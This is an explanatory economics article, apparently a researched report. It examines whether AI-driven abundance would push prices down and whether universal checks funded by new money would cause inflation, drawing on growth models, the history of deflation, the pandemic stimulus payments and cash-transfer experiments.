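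Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% larger. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. The table shows the formula's results for larger shares of the economy, including the share that would have to be automated to reach the tenfold output Musk predicts.

| σ | Output if a third of GDP is automated | Output if 95% is automated | Share needed for tenfold output |
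|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 3.6 times | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times | 90% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times | 54% |

Cognitive workers earn roughly a third of GDP, so in the first row, AI that did all mental work perfectly and for free would raise output by only 19%. But the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely and which could change as companies reorganize around AI.

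The formula also assumes that the remaining tasks keep the same workers and machines. If everyone AI displaced moved into those tasks and did them equally well, automating a third of GDP would raise output by up to 78%. Tenfold output would then require automating 80% of the economy instead of 99.5%. Musk's case for the checks assumes that displaced workers do not find other jobs, so the smaller gains in the table would apply.

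Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, in a preliminary paper whose numbers may change. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even that faster growth is well below the 18% that money-financed checks of $1,000 a month would need in 2040.

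The history of computing gives some support to the slower path. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organizations and governments may adapt slowly.

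The obvious reply is that AI, unlike earlier computers, may not need a person to tell it what to do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones has presented, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate a great deal once machines have taken over nearly every task, so he and his critics disagree mostly about how long that will take.

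### Does it matter where new money enters?

Earle also objects in The American Spectator that new money reaches some people and industries before others, so it raises some prices first. Those price changes redirect workers and investment, and cheap credit can encourage projects that fail when lending tightens. KapamilyaPH's unsigned April 2026 article *AI Abundance Won't End Inflation, Nor Make Money Meaningless* makes the same case with several of the same sentences, so Earle probably wrote it too.

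The idea goes back to Richard Cantillon, an 18th-century banker and economist, who observed that when a new mine brings gold into a country, the mine's owners and workers spend it first, while prices are still low. By the time the gold reaches everyone else, prices have gone up.

Universal checks would give everyone the same amount at about the same time, which makes them fairer in that respect than money that enters through banks or bond markets. The spending would still be uneven. Tenants would spend much of the money on rent, and landlords might then use it to buy shares or more property. Rents might rise within months, while software prices hardly changed.

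This shows that the checks could distort relative prices, but not that they would cause general inflation. On the island, the average price ends up the same whether the new $200 goes first to the plots or to the bread, as long as people end up spending $1,200 on the same goods. Earle stresses that prices are relative, but the average can rise, fall or stay steady with any set of relative prices. He expects AI to push down the prices of many goods, "perhaps dramatically so".

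His argument does imply inflation if either of two further conditions holds. First, companies often raise prices faster than they cut them, so if checks shift spending toward housing, rents may rise at once while other prices fall slowly, and the average rises for a time. Second, the distortions may waste so much investment that output grows more slowly than it otherwise would. For example, if cheap credit drew robots and steel into luxury towers that nobody wanted, people would have fewer useful goods to spend their checks on.

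### What could keep housing affordable?

The most direct remedy is to allow more homes on the same land. If a single house sits on a $200,000 plot, its land costs $200,000. If the city lets a builder put 20 apartments there, the plot will become more valuable, but even at $1 million the land costs only $50,000 per home. Cheap robot construction would make tall buildings affordable in more places. But many cities forbid them, and homeowners often vote to keep the bans because scarcity protects the value of their houses.

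The Henry George School of Social Science favors funding the checks from land values. In the school's reply to Musk, Ibrahima Dramé accepts Musk's reasoning for goods whose supply can grow, but not for land, whose supply is fixed. Dramé says this limit does not invalidate the case for payments, and recalls that Henry George, the 19th-century American economist the school is named after, proposed paying every citizen a dividend from rising land values.

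The usual way to collect that money is to tax the value of a site, excluding the building. Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year in rent, and investors want a 5% return, so it sells for $200,000. If the government takes $5,000 of the rent each year, the plot will sell for $100,000. The landlord cannot pass the tax on, because he was already charging as much as tenants would pay and the tax does not reduce the supply of land. So the tax lowers the price of land but not the rent. This would help Musk's plan because, if checks push up rents, the government can take back much of the increase and use it to fund the next checks without creating new money. However, the tax would impose large losses on current landowners.

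Even without either policy, most people could be better off. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) recounts Baumol's view that a growing economy can afford its expensive services, because it can spend a rising share of its income on them and still have more goods. In the chair example, a country that kept the same number of barbers and chair makers would have as many haircuts as before and ten times as many chairs.

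The household in the two-part example has a similar choice. After ten years, its original $100 still buys everything it used to, with $1.74 left over. If it moved to a home half as large, it would spend about $46 on shelter, and the other $54 would buy nearly eight times as many other goods as it bought at the start. Many families would think that a good trade. The tenant who began by spending half her income on rent would have a harder choice, because on the same income she could no longer afford her apartment even if she bought nothing else.

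## Would prices fall too far if no checks were sent?

Prices could fall a long way without doing much harm as long as total spending held up, but even a modest fall could do great harm if spending collapsed. Musk's stronger argument, that the government must issue dollars to people to keep prices from plunging, assumes that spending would otherwise collapse.

Ellen Brown, the lawyer who supports Treasury-issued money, sets out the reasoning more fully than Musk has. It has four steps:

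1. AI and robots raise output enormously.
2. Machines do the work, so most wages disappear.
3. People without wages cannot buy the extra goods, and machines do not shop, so spending falls behind output.
4. Sellers cut prices, lose revenue, lay off their remaining workers and go bankrupt, which reduces spending again.

She compares the result to the 1930s, when food rotted in the fields while the unemployed went hungry. The first two steps are Musk's usual forecasts about growth and jobs. Even if both come true, the third step does not necessarily follow.

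### Who would buy what the robots make?

Suppose a few people own all the robots on the bread island and employ nobody. With $1,000 of money and no checks, 1,000 loaves sell for $1 each, and the owners receive the whole $1,000, which they can spend again. If they spend it all on bread for their horses, the price stays at $1 while the bakers starve. If they instead lock $400 in a drawer, spending drops to $600 and the price of a loaf falls to 60 cents. The robots lowered the price from $2 to $1, and the further 40-cent drop comes from the owners holding back money.

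Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, made the same point in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). "The income has to go somewhere," he said of a widely read February 2026 essay by Citrini, which imagined AI replacing white-collar workers so that output kept rising while wages almost vanished. His interviewer, David Beckworth, described how Alex Imas had tested this scenario in three economic models. In one, demand can collapse because the owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Beckworth thought all three models needed extreme assumptions, and expected governments to act long before things got that far.

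Rich people save more, but most saving pays for someone else's spending. Halperin mentioned that Meta had just sold about $27 billion in bonds, at a time when AI companies were borrowing heavily for data centers. As long as companies want to borrow that much, they will probably spend the owners' savings. Prices could fall too far later if the building boom ended and nobody wanted to borrow those savings.

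### Social Credit

The British engineer C. H. Douglas made a similar argument after the First World War. He divided a company's costs into payments to people, such as wages and dividends (A), and payments to other organizations, such as suppliers and banks (B). Prices have to cover A plus B, but people receive only A, so he concluded that they could never afford everything the economy made. His movement, Social Credit, wanted the state to fill the gap with new credit, partly through a "national dividend" for every citizen. Douglas expected the dividend to replace wages as machines did more of the work.

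The standard refutation is that one company's B becomes another company's A. Take $1,000 worth of bread, and count each owner's profit as a payment to a person:

| Business | Pays to other businesses (B) | Pays to people (A) | Sells its product for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Miller | $300 | $200 | $500 |
| Baker | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

The baker pays people only $500, but the miller and the farmer have paid them another $500, so the total is $1,000, enough to buy the bread. Douglas objected that the farm workers would have spent their wages long before the bread reached the shops. But in an economy that runs continuously, farmers are paying for next year's wheat while bakers sell this year's bread.

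If robots replaced everyone in the table, the wages would become profits and the total would still be $1,000. Automation therefore does not by itself create a shortage of income, though the people who receive the income may not spend it. John Maynard Keynes, who thought that too little spending caused depressions, rejected Douglas's theorem in 1936 but credited him with noticing the problem. Voters in the Canadian province of Alberta elected a Social Credit government in 1935 on a promise of $25 a month for every adult. The courts struck down its banking laws, and the government never paid the promised dividend.

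Brown's own monetary theory has a similar weakness. She is broadly right that banks create nearly all money by lending. She also says that borrowers can never repay it all because banks do not create the money for the interest. But banks spend the interest on salaries, dividends and other costs, so borrowers can earn it back. She is more careful than Musk about timing. She suggests adding a public share fund like Altman's, partly because it could start small and avoid large payments before the extra goods exist.

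### Two reasons for prices to fall

The price of bread can halve because the islanders make more of it or because they spend less.

| | Loaves | Total spending | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | $1,000 | $2 |
| Robots double output | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |
| People halve their spending | 500 | $500 | $1 |

When robots double output, sellers take in as much money as before and each loaf costs less to make. Economists call this productivity-driven deflation. When people halve their spending, which causes demand-driven deflation, sellers take in half as much but owe the same wages and debt payments. They then lay off workers, and output probably drops below 500 loaves.

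In *Less Than Zero* (1997), the economist George Selgin argues that central banks should prevent deflation caused by falling demand but allow deflation caused by rising productivity, a rule he calls the productivity norm. US productivity rose by about 2% a year from 1948 to 1976, so under his rule consumer prices would have roughly halved instead of nearly tripling.

Economists often worry about deflation because employers find it hard to cut wages. Under Selgin's rule, employers would not have to cut them, since a worker on the same pay could buy more each year. The rule also means that fewer companies have to change their prices. Halperin, whose research builds on this idea, imagines a town with 100 firms, one of which learns to produce more cheaply. If the central bank keeps the average price stable, that firm has to cut its price and the other 99 have to raise theirs. If the central bank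 lets the average fall, only the first firm has to change its price.

Beckworth applies this reasoning to an economy in which AI raises real output by 6% a year, as Elsie Jang describes in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*. He would have the central bank keep total dollar income growing by 4% a year, so prices would fall by about 2% a year. After ten years, prices would be 17% lower and total dollar income 48% higher.

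Beckworth's rule leaves almost no room for money-financed checks. If velocity is steady, 4% income growth needs 4% money growth, and bank lending already supplies about that much. If output grows 6%, keeping prices level would take another two percentage points of money growth, or about $110 a month per person at today's money supply. Reaching the Fed's 2% inflation target would take about $225 a month per person. At that rate of output growth, even a government determined to stop prices from falling would have no monetary reason to pay a high income.

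At the 26% growth Musk forecast in March, Beckworth's 4% rule would make prices fall by about 17% a year. That strengthens the monetary case for large checks, but the case still depends on whether falling prices do harm. Selgin's rule doesn't always require prices to fall, either. The economist Scott Sumner notes in *Some thoughts on Selgin’s productivity norm* that a central bank could target 2% annual wage growth, which would keep inflation near zero on average.

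Selgin also wants the central bank to create money whenever velocity falls. If the robot owners put $400 in a drawer, he would want it replaced, as Musk would. They disagree about what to do when output soars and people keep spending.

### What happened when prices fell before

Britain had falling prices from 1873 to 1896, as did the United States over much the same period. People at the time called it the Great Depression. Selgin uses figures from Friedman and Schwartz to show that it was mostly a depression in prices. The general price level fell by 22%, while income per person rose by 5% in pounds and by 34% in purchasing power. In a passage quoted in *Selgin writes* (2009), he says that productivity was rising quickly and businesses could afford to charge less for their goods "as long as it was costing less to make them".

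The causes were more mixed than that suggests. *Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish, 2004) used a statistical model to separate the effects of money and productivity in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1913. It found that a shortage of money and rising productivity both pushed prices down, but that the shortage of money had little effect on output, and it called the deflation "primarily good". *Is Deflation depressing?* (Bordo and Redish), a companion study of the United States and Canada, found that money did more to determine output in Canada. Bordo and Filardo (2004) describe the years from 1873 to 1896 as a good deflation that turned somewhat bad. There were severe recessions in the early 1890s.

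Broader studies find little connection between deflation and depression outside the 1930s. *Deflation and Depression* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2004) looked at 17 countries over more than 100 years and found "virtually no evidence" of a link once the 1930s were excluded. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015), from the Bank for International Settlements, compared growth in up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. The table gives average growth in real output per person.

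| Period | Years of inflation | Years of deflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1920–1938 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| All years | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The large interwar gap comes mainly from the 1930s. In the United States, output fell by almost a third between 1929 and 1933, consumer prices fell by almost a quarter, and unemployment rose from 3% to 25%. Japan had the longest deflation since 1945, but its prices fell by only 4% in total between 1998 and 2012. Its output per person grew by 10% from 2000 to 2013, nearly as much as the 12% growth in the United States.

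This evidence counts against the idea that falling prices must cause a slump, but it is much less helpful for judging Musk's scenario. Prices in the late 19th century typically fell by 1% to 3% a year, not 17%, and most people had jobs. British workers gained from cheaper goods because employers kept paying them, whereas those wages disappear in the second step of Musk's argument.

### Debts do not shrink with prices

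Many economists still think any deflation is dangerous, whatever its cause. The Cato Institute attributes this view to Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. One worry is debt. Statement's *Can AI Really Bring Back Cheap Money?* describes the other, that shoppers wait for lower prices, which weakens demand and pushes prices down further.

The American economist Irving Fisher explained the debt problem in 1933. When heavily indebted people rush to sell what they own and repay their banks, deposits disappear and prices fall. Each dollar they still owe then becomes harder to earn. Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20%, but a dollar bought about 75% more than before, so they owed 40% more measured in goods.

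How much falling prices hurt a household depends on its income. Suppose a family earning $7,200 a month borrows $300,000 for 30 years at a fixed 6% and pays about $1,800 a month. Prices then fall by 5% a year for ten years, until $60 buys what $100 used to.

| | Monthly income | Share spent on the mortgage | What is left, in starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $7,200 | 25% | $5,400 |
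| After ten years, same pay | $7,200 | 25% | $9,020 |
| After ten years, pay down 5% a year | $4,310 | 42% | $4,190 |

If productivity drives the deflation and the family's pay holds steady, the family can buy far more than before. The lender gains too, because each payment buys more. If pay falls along with prices, the family is 22% worse off after paying the mortgage, even though its full income buys as much as it did at the start. A family that loses all its wages cannot pay the mortgage in either case.

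Borio and colleagues looked for Fisher's effect and found no sign that high debt had made falling consumer prices more harmful. They call this analysis exploratory because the early debt data are poor. Falling property prices did much more harm, especially where households and companies owed a lot.

If a robot boom made construction so cheap that a $500,000 house at the edge of a city fell to $230,000, a family with a $400,000 mortgage on it would owe $170,000 more than the house was worth. Its members might keep their jobs and pay less for groceries, but selling the house would not raise enough to repay the bank. Millions of such loans could put banks in trouble, even though productivity had caused the fall in prices.

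### Would deflation help with the national debt?

Musk says only AI can solve the national debt, but Ma points out that the deflation Musk expects would increase the debt in real terms. AI would have to raise total income in dollars to make up for that.

Beckworth's example shows how much less growth would reduce the debt burden if prices fell. If debt starts at 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 4%, and the government borrows only to pay interest, then 6% real growth and 2% inflation would reduce the debt to about 96% of GDP in a year. If prices instead fell by 2% with the same real growth, the debt would stay at 100%. If a collapse in demand cut total dollar income by 5%, it would rise to about 109%. Something like this happened between 1929 and 1933, when the federal debt grew by about a third in dollars but rose from 16% to about 40% of GDP.

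Musk also expects interest rates to fall to zero, but rapid growth usually pushes them up. Halperin explains that people who expect to be richer save less, and companies borrow more to invest. In one of Selgin's examples, productivity rises by 4% a year and prices fall by 4%, yet the interest rate stays at 5% because machines become more profitable to own. Zero rates are typical of a slump in demand, when the debt rises relative to income. Musk's hopes for the debt depend on dollar incomes continuing to grow, but when he warns that checks are essential, he assumes that spending will collapse without them.

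### Can the Fed prevent deflation without checks?

The Fed can respond to weak spending without sending anyone a check. It usually cuts interest rates, which encourages people and companies to borrow. It can now cut rates by almost four percentage points before they reach zero, and it can also buy bonds. The Chicago Fed modeled how the Fed might react to faster productivity growth. If the growth comes as a surprise, inflation falls, and the Fed would set a lower interest rate under its usual rule. It would set a higher one if people expected the growth, because they would start spending their future income early.

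Lower rates would be a poor remedy for the situation Musk describes. A person with no income cannot get a loan at any rate. Companies can, and they might use it to build more robots, which would eventually add to the glut of goods. Selgin and Beckworth also warn that fighting productivity-driven deflation with cheap credit can feed bubbles. Selgin's example is the 1920s, when US prices were stable while real income per person rose by 35% between 1921 and 1929. He thinks prices should have fallen, and that the money created to hold them up helped to inflate the stock market. (The rise looks larger than it should because 1921 was a recession year.)

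Checks would give money directly to people who need to buy things. If spending had collapsed and interest rates were already at zero, that would be a good reason to prefer checks to more cheap credit, and it is the usual argument for helicopter money. Congress could also cut taxes or pay for public works, though a tax cut would do little for someone who earns nothing.

### People with no income at all

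Jang calls productivity-driven deflation an "excellent free market solution" for sharing the gains from AI, because lower prices reach every shopper without a new tax or agency. But she identifies two large gaps. If one company came to dominate AI, it could keep its prices high and take the gains as profit. And if AI took away some people's wages altogether, cheaper goods would not help them because they would have no money to spend.

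A central bank cannot close the second gap, because it can keep total spending steady but cannot control who does the spending. Halperin says monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse, while sharing the gains is a job for taxes and government payments. The need to share the gains is the best argument for Musk's checks, and it holds whether prices are rising or falling.

The government need not create new money for such payments. On the bread island, suppose it taxes the robot owners $400 and gives the money to the bakers. Total spending is still $1,000, a loaf still costs $1, and the bakers can buy 400 loaves that would have gone to the racehorses. If the government prints the $400 instead, people spend $1,400 and a loaf costs $1.40. Bread is still cheaper than the $2 it cost before the robots, so Musk's method also works in this example, but the bakers can buy only about 286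 loaves.

Ibrahima Dramé's exception for land is another reason not to rely on falling prices alone. In the Henry George School of Social Science reply to Musk, he recalls the idea of a land-value dividend. It would draw on gains from population growth and better technology, so it could grow with an AI boom. It would also pay people who earn no wages, without adding to the money supply.

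## Have government checks raised prices before?

In 2020 and 2021 the US government sent most Americans three rounds of checks, and by June 2022 inflation had reached 9.1%, its highest in 40 years. In rural Kenya, cash payments that were about four times as large relative to the local economy raised prices by about 0.1%.

### The pandemic checks

| Relief law | Check per adult | Check per child | Cost of the checks | Cost of the whole package |
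|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $1,200 | $500 | $271 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| December 2020 | $600 | $600 | $141 billion | $0.9 trillion |
| March 2021 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $402 billion | $1.9 trillion |

Single people earning up to $75,000 and couples earning up to $150,000 received the full amounts, and richer households received less or nothing. A couple with two children could get $11,400 in all. The three rounds cost about $814 billion, which would pay for universal checks of $1,000 a month for about ten weeks.

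The checks made up only about a sixth of the three packages, which also funded larger unemployment benefits, business loans and aid to states. Relative to GDP, the packages were about four and a half times as large as the stimulus that followed the 2008 financial crisis, according to *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023).

Congress borrowed the money, but the Fed bought about $3.3 trillion of Treasury debt from investors over the next two years, so much of the borrowing ended up as new money. M2, a broad measure of the money supply, rose from about $15.3 trillion at the end of 2019 to $21.7 trillion in spring 2022. In February 2021 it was 27% larger than a year earlier, the fastest growth in more than 60 years of records.

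Prices took a long time to respond. Inflation was 0.1% in May 2020 and still 1.4% in January 2021, nine months after the first checks went out. It then climbed to 5.4% in June 2021 and 7.0% in December, peaked in June 2022, and fell back to 3.0% by June 2023. Someone judging the first round of checks at the end of 2020 would have concluded that large checks do not cause inflation.

The delay shows up as a fall in velocity. The table's figures are approximate. The price column is calculated from the other three and covers everything the economy produces, not just consumer goods.

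| Period | Money | Velocity | Output | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 to early 2021 | +28% | −19% | +1% | +3% |
| Early 2021 to end of 2022 | +9% | +8% | +5% | +12% |
| End of 2022 to 2026 | +5% | +14% | +9% | +10% |

Once people could spend normally again, prices rose faster than the money supply. Velocity is now back to its level at the end of 2019. Over the whole period, money grew by about 46%, output by about 16% and prices by about 25%. A monetarist would have predicted this, but it doesn't prove that the new money caused the inflation, because the quantity equation balances by definition.

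### How much did the payments add to inflation?

*Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022), by Liu, Rivera-Reyes and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares the United States with nine other rich countries. US inflation excluding food and energy rose from under 2% in early 2021 to more than 4%, and stayed high for the rest of the year. The average in the other countries rose from about 1% to 2.5%. Americans' disposable income had also risen much more than incomes in the other countries, peaking after the March 2020 law and again after the March 2021 law.

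The researchers divided the countries into those that gave generous income support and those that gave less. They then estimated what US inflation would have been if the government had given only as much as the second group, and found that the extra support had added about 3 percentage points by the end of 2021. The margin of error is wide because the period is so short, and the estimate is near the top of the range in other studies.

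Those 3 points cover all the support, not just the checks. The checks were a sixth of the packages' total cost but about half of the money that went directly to households. As a rough guide, their proportional share would be between half a point and a point and a half.

Liu and Rivera-Reyes add that the economy might have fallen into deflation without the support. That supports Musk's second argument, that checks can keep prices from falling when spending collapses. The first checks arrived in April 2020, when unemployment was 14.7%, and caused no visible inflation that year.

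Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, instead broke inflation down by its immediate causes. Their model has four equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run expectations of inflation. Its inputs were energy prices, food prices, the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker, and how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage".

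NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US* found that shortages were the main source of inflation in the second quarter of 2021, and that energy prices explain much of the further rise in late 2021 and early 2022. It reports that oil rose from less than $70 a barrel in late summer 2021 to more than $100 for most of March to July 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The tight labor market, which many critics of the 2021 checks had worried about, contributed little at first, but its effect was still growing in early 2023. Without any of these shocks, inflation would probably have stayed at around 2% or slightly more.

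Cars show how the shortages worked. American factories were assembling 11.7 million vehicles a year in July 2020, but a lack of computer chips cut that to below 9 million by fall 2021. Buyers still wanted cars, so dealers' stocks fell to record lows and prices jumped. Prices elsewhere did not fall enough to compensate. Bernanke and Blanchard explain that a company that cannot make more responds to extra demand by raising its price, while a company that loses customers mostly cuts production rather than its price.

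They give no figure for the effect of the checks, but they conclude that strong demand set off the inflation. They attribute that demand to easy fiscal and monetary policy, savings built up during the pandemic, and the reopening of the economy.

A third estimate comes from Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, who studied 37 mostly rich countries. They start from the idea that a government must eventually cover its debts with taxes or spending cuts. If it suddenly spends more and people do not expect it to do either, prices rise until inflation has reduced the real value of the debt by enough to make up the difference. In their model,

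extra inflation per year ≈ share paid for by inflation × extra spending ÷ (debt × average years until the government repays it)

Suppose a government with debt equal to 100% of GDP, repaid in five years on average, spends an extra 10% of GDP. If inflation covered the full cost, prices would have to rise about 2 percentage points a year faster than expected for five years, reducing the real value of the debt by about 10%. If inflation covered 80% of the cost, prices would have to rise 1.6 points a year faster. If the debt were only 50% of GDP, covering that 80% would take 3.2 points a year, because there would be less debt to erode.

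Barro and Bianchi estimate that the share was about 80% in the pandemic, compared with about 8% in normal times. The United States fits the pattern well. Its inflation and its spending (after dividing by debt and its duration) were both slightly above the middle of the group.

The result depends on the method, however. An earlier version, *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2022*, put the share at only 40% to 50%. The later version leaves out spending from 2022 and adds inflation from 2023. Its main comparison also treats the 17 countries that use the euro as one economy, which leaves 21 data points. When the researchers didn't divide the rise in spending by the debt, its link with inflation was no longer statistically significant.

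The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they classify the same price increases differently. If a family spent its checks on a used car while chips were scarce, Bernanke and Blanchard would count the higher price under shortages, and Liu and Rivera-Reyes would count it under income support. Both choices are reasonable, since the price would have risen less with more chips or fewer checks.

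The studies disagree about how unusual US inflation was. Liu and Rivera-Reyes's analysis stopped at the end of 2021, when US inflation was well above inflation elsewhere. By October 2022, inflation was about 11% in Britain and the euro area, above the US peak of 9.1%, although governments there had sent households much less money. Bell, Jordà and colleagues (2024), in *International Influences on U.S. Inflation*, point out that inflation rose and fell similarly in many countries. Europe's later inflation makes it hard to blame US checks for most of the US peak, but it doesn't show that the checks had no effect in 2021, because Europe depended far more on Russian gas.

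### Payments that barely moved prices

The largest experiment on cash and prices took place in western Kenya between 2014 and 2017. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with GiveDirectly, a charity one of them co-founded. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in three payments over eight months. That was three-quarters of an average recipient household's annual spending. In participating villages, the money came to about 16% of local GDP in the 12 months when payments peaked.

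The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive money. They also varied the share of villages that received it from one area to the next, to measure effects on neighbors. Every month they collected prices for 70 products in local markets, gathering more than 320,000 prices in all. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and the researchers could rule out an average rise of more than about 0.2%. Even in the months with the largest payments, the estimated effect was less than 1%.

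Output rose instead. Each dollar of cash raised local production by an estimated $2.50, although the true figure could be below $1. Households that got no money spent 13% more, mainly because they earned higher wages. Land prices rose by an estimated 9% to 14%, which would fit with the supply of land being fixed, but the data were too noisy to be sure of the increase.

About four-fifths of the spending went on what local people produced, so goods from outside the area were not the main reason prices held steady. Egger and colleagues tentatively attribute the steady prices to spare capacity in the businesses. Most were run by the owner alone, and the average non-farm business had about two customers an hour. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without buying a second mill.

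*The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) studies a Mexican government program that randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to one of three groups. Households in the first group received about $20 worth of food each month, including rice, oil and canned fish. Those in the second received a similar value in cash, and those in the third received nothing. About 89% of households qualified, so the aid was close to universal in the villages that received it.

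Cash had no detectable effect on prices overall. But food prices rose by 1.5% in poorer and more remote villages, where the cash added about 10% to total income. Those villages had few shops, and shopkeepers had trouble getting more stock. The food boxes lowered the prices of the foods they contained by 3.7%, because they added to supply as well as to purchasing power. Egger and colleagues also cite a larger effect from the Philippines, where cash payments raised the prices of protein-rich foods by 5% to 7%.

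Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund every year since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 each. In 2019 the dividend went to about 630,000 people and totaled about 2% of the state's GDP. Between the early 1980s and 2019, consumer prices rose by about 130% in Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, and by 156% nationally. This comparison, which supporters of universal payments often cite, is weak evidence because Alaska has no control group and a crash in oil prices in 1986 depressed its rents for years. The comparison suggests only that a dividend of this size does not cause runaway inflation.

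### What separates the cases

| Case | Size of payments | Spare capacity | Goods from elsewhere | Source of the money | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2020–21 | checks about 4% of GDP, packages over 20% | large in 2020, small by late 2021 | limited by shortages | borrowing, much of it turned into new money | about +3 points by end of 2021 (all support) |
| Kenya | 16% of local GDP | large | about a fifth of spending | foreign donors | +0.1% |
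| Mexico, remote villages | 10% of village income | not measured | hard to get | national government | food +1.5% |
| Mexico, other villages | under 10% of village income | not measured | easier to get | national government | none detected |
| Alaska | about 2% of state GDP | varied | most goods | oil fund | none visible |

Spare capacity probably explains most of the difference between Kenya and the United States in 2021. Suppose the robots on the bread island could bake 1,500 loaves, but people have only $1,200 and buy 1,000 loaves at $1.20 each. If the government prints another $600, the bakery can sell the other 500 loaves without raising its price. Any money beyond that makes bread more expensive.

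If AI put millions of people out of work, the economy would resemble Kenya's in one respect, with many people available to work. Employers would not have to raise wages to find staff, which would remove the upward pressure on prices from a tight labor market. Bernanke and Blanchard found that pressure more persistent than the effect of shortages.

But unemployed people can help meet extra demand only if producers are short of labor. In spring 2021 about 6% of American workers were unemployed, and car prices rose anyway because factories were short of chips. Musk expects machines to do most of the work, so chips, electricity and the number of robots would limit production. If companies were already running every robot around the clock, larger checks would raise prices until someone built more robots, no matter how many people were out of work.

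A Mexican shopkeeper can restock from the next town, and Alaskan shops can order more from Seattle. A whole country can get more goods from elsewhere only by importing them. US imports of goods rose by about a fifth in 2021, but around a hundred container ships ended up waiting outside the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. If other countries sent out checks too, they would compete for the same goods.

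Musk is relying on robots to supply the extra goods that the Mexican villages got from outside, so the food boxes are a better model of his plan than the cash payments. If the extra goods arrived along with the checks, prices could fall, as they did for the boxed foods. If the checks came first, prices could rise, as they did in the remote villages that received cash.

Musk's checks would also be much larger than any of these payments, or last much longer. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion every year, which is most of what the three pandemic packages cost together. Kenyan households knew that their third payment was the last. Idle shops and machines can absorb a one-time rise in spending, but continuing payments would eventually use up that spare capacity unless output kept growing. In Quartz's *Prices are rising. But why?*, Òscar Jordà, one of the San Francisco Fed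 economists, says the United States had passed no package as large as the pandemic laws since the Second World War. Even those laws give little basis for predicting the effects of a permanent program.

The source of the money matters less in a village than in a country. Nobody in the Kenyan villages paid for the transfers, so they had the same effect there as newly created money, yet prices hardly moved. The payments came to less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, too little to affect prices nationally. Of these cases, only the pandemic packages involved much money that was new to the whole country, as it would be under Musk's plan.

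In Barro and Bianchi's theory, what people expect the government to do later matters even more. If Americans believed that Musk's checks would never lead to higher taxes or spending cuts, inflation would have to cover the whole cost by reducing the real value of the national debt. That debt is about 100% of GDP, and checks of $1,000 a month would cost 12.8% of GDP a year, so even wiping out the debt would pay for less than eight years of checks. The calculation leaves out any extra tax revenue from an AI boom because Barro and Bianchi assume that growth does not change.

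## Has AI slowed US inflation so far?

AI has not visibly slowed US inflation. Consumer prices were about 4% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. The AI boom was probably pushing them up slightly, because companies were spending heavily on data centers before AI had made many household goods cheaper.

### Prices and interest rates in late 2026

The United States has two main measures of consumer inflation, the CPI and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. The Fed uses the PCE index for its 2% target. Economists also look at both without food and energy, whose prices swing so much that they can hide the underlying trend.

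| | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CPI, change in the month | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| CPI, change over a year | +3.7% | about +4% |
| CPI without food and energy, over a year | +2.6% | about +2.8% |
| PCE index, over a year | +3.6% | +3.8% |
| PCE index without food and energy, over a year | +3.1% | +3.3% |

The October PCE figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Core PCE inflation was at a three-year high, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). The Labor Department gave no annual CPI rate for October 2026 because a government shutdown had left it without data for October 2025. In *Price pressures persisted in October* (2026), Axios reporter Courtenay Brown estimated the rate by assuming that the missing figure was halfway between those for September and November 2025.

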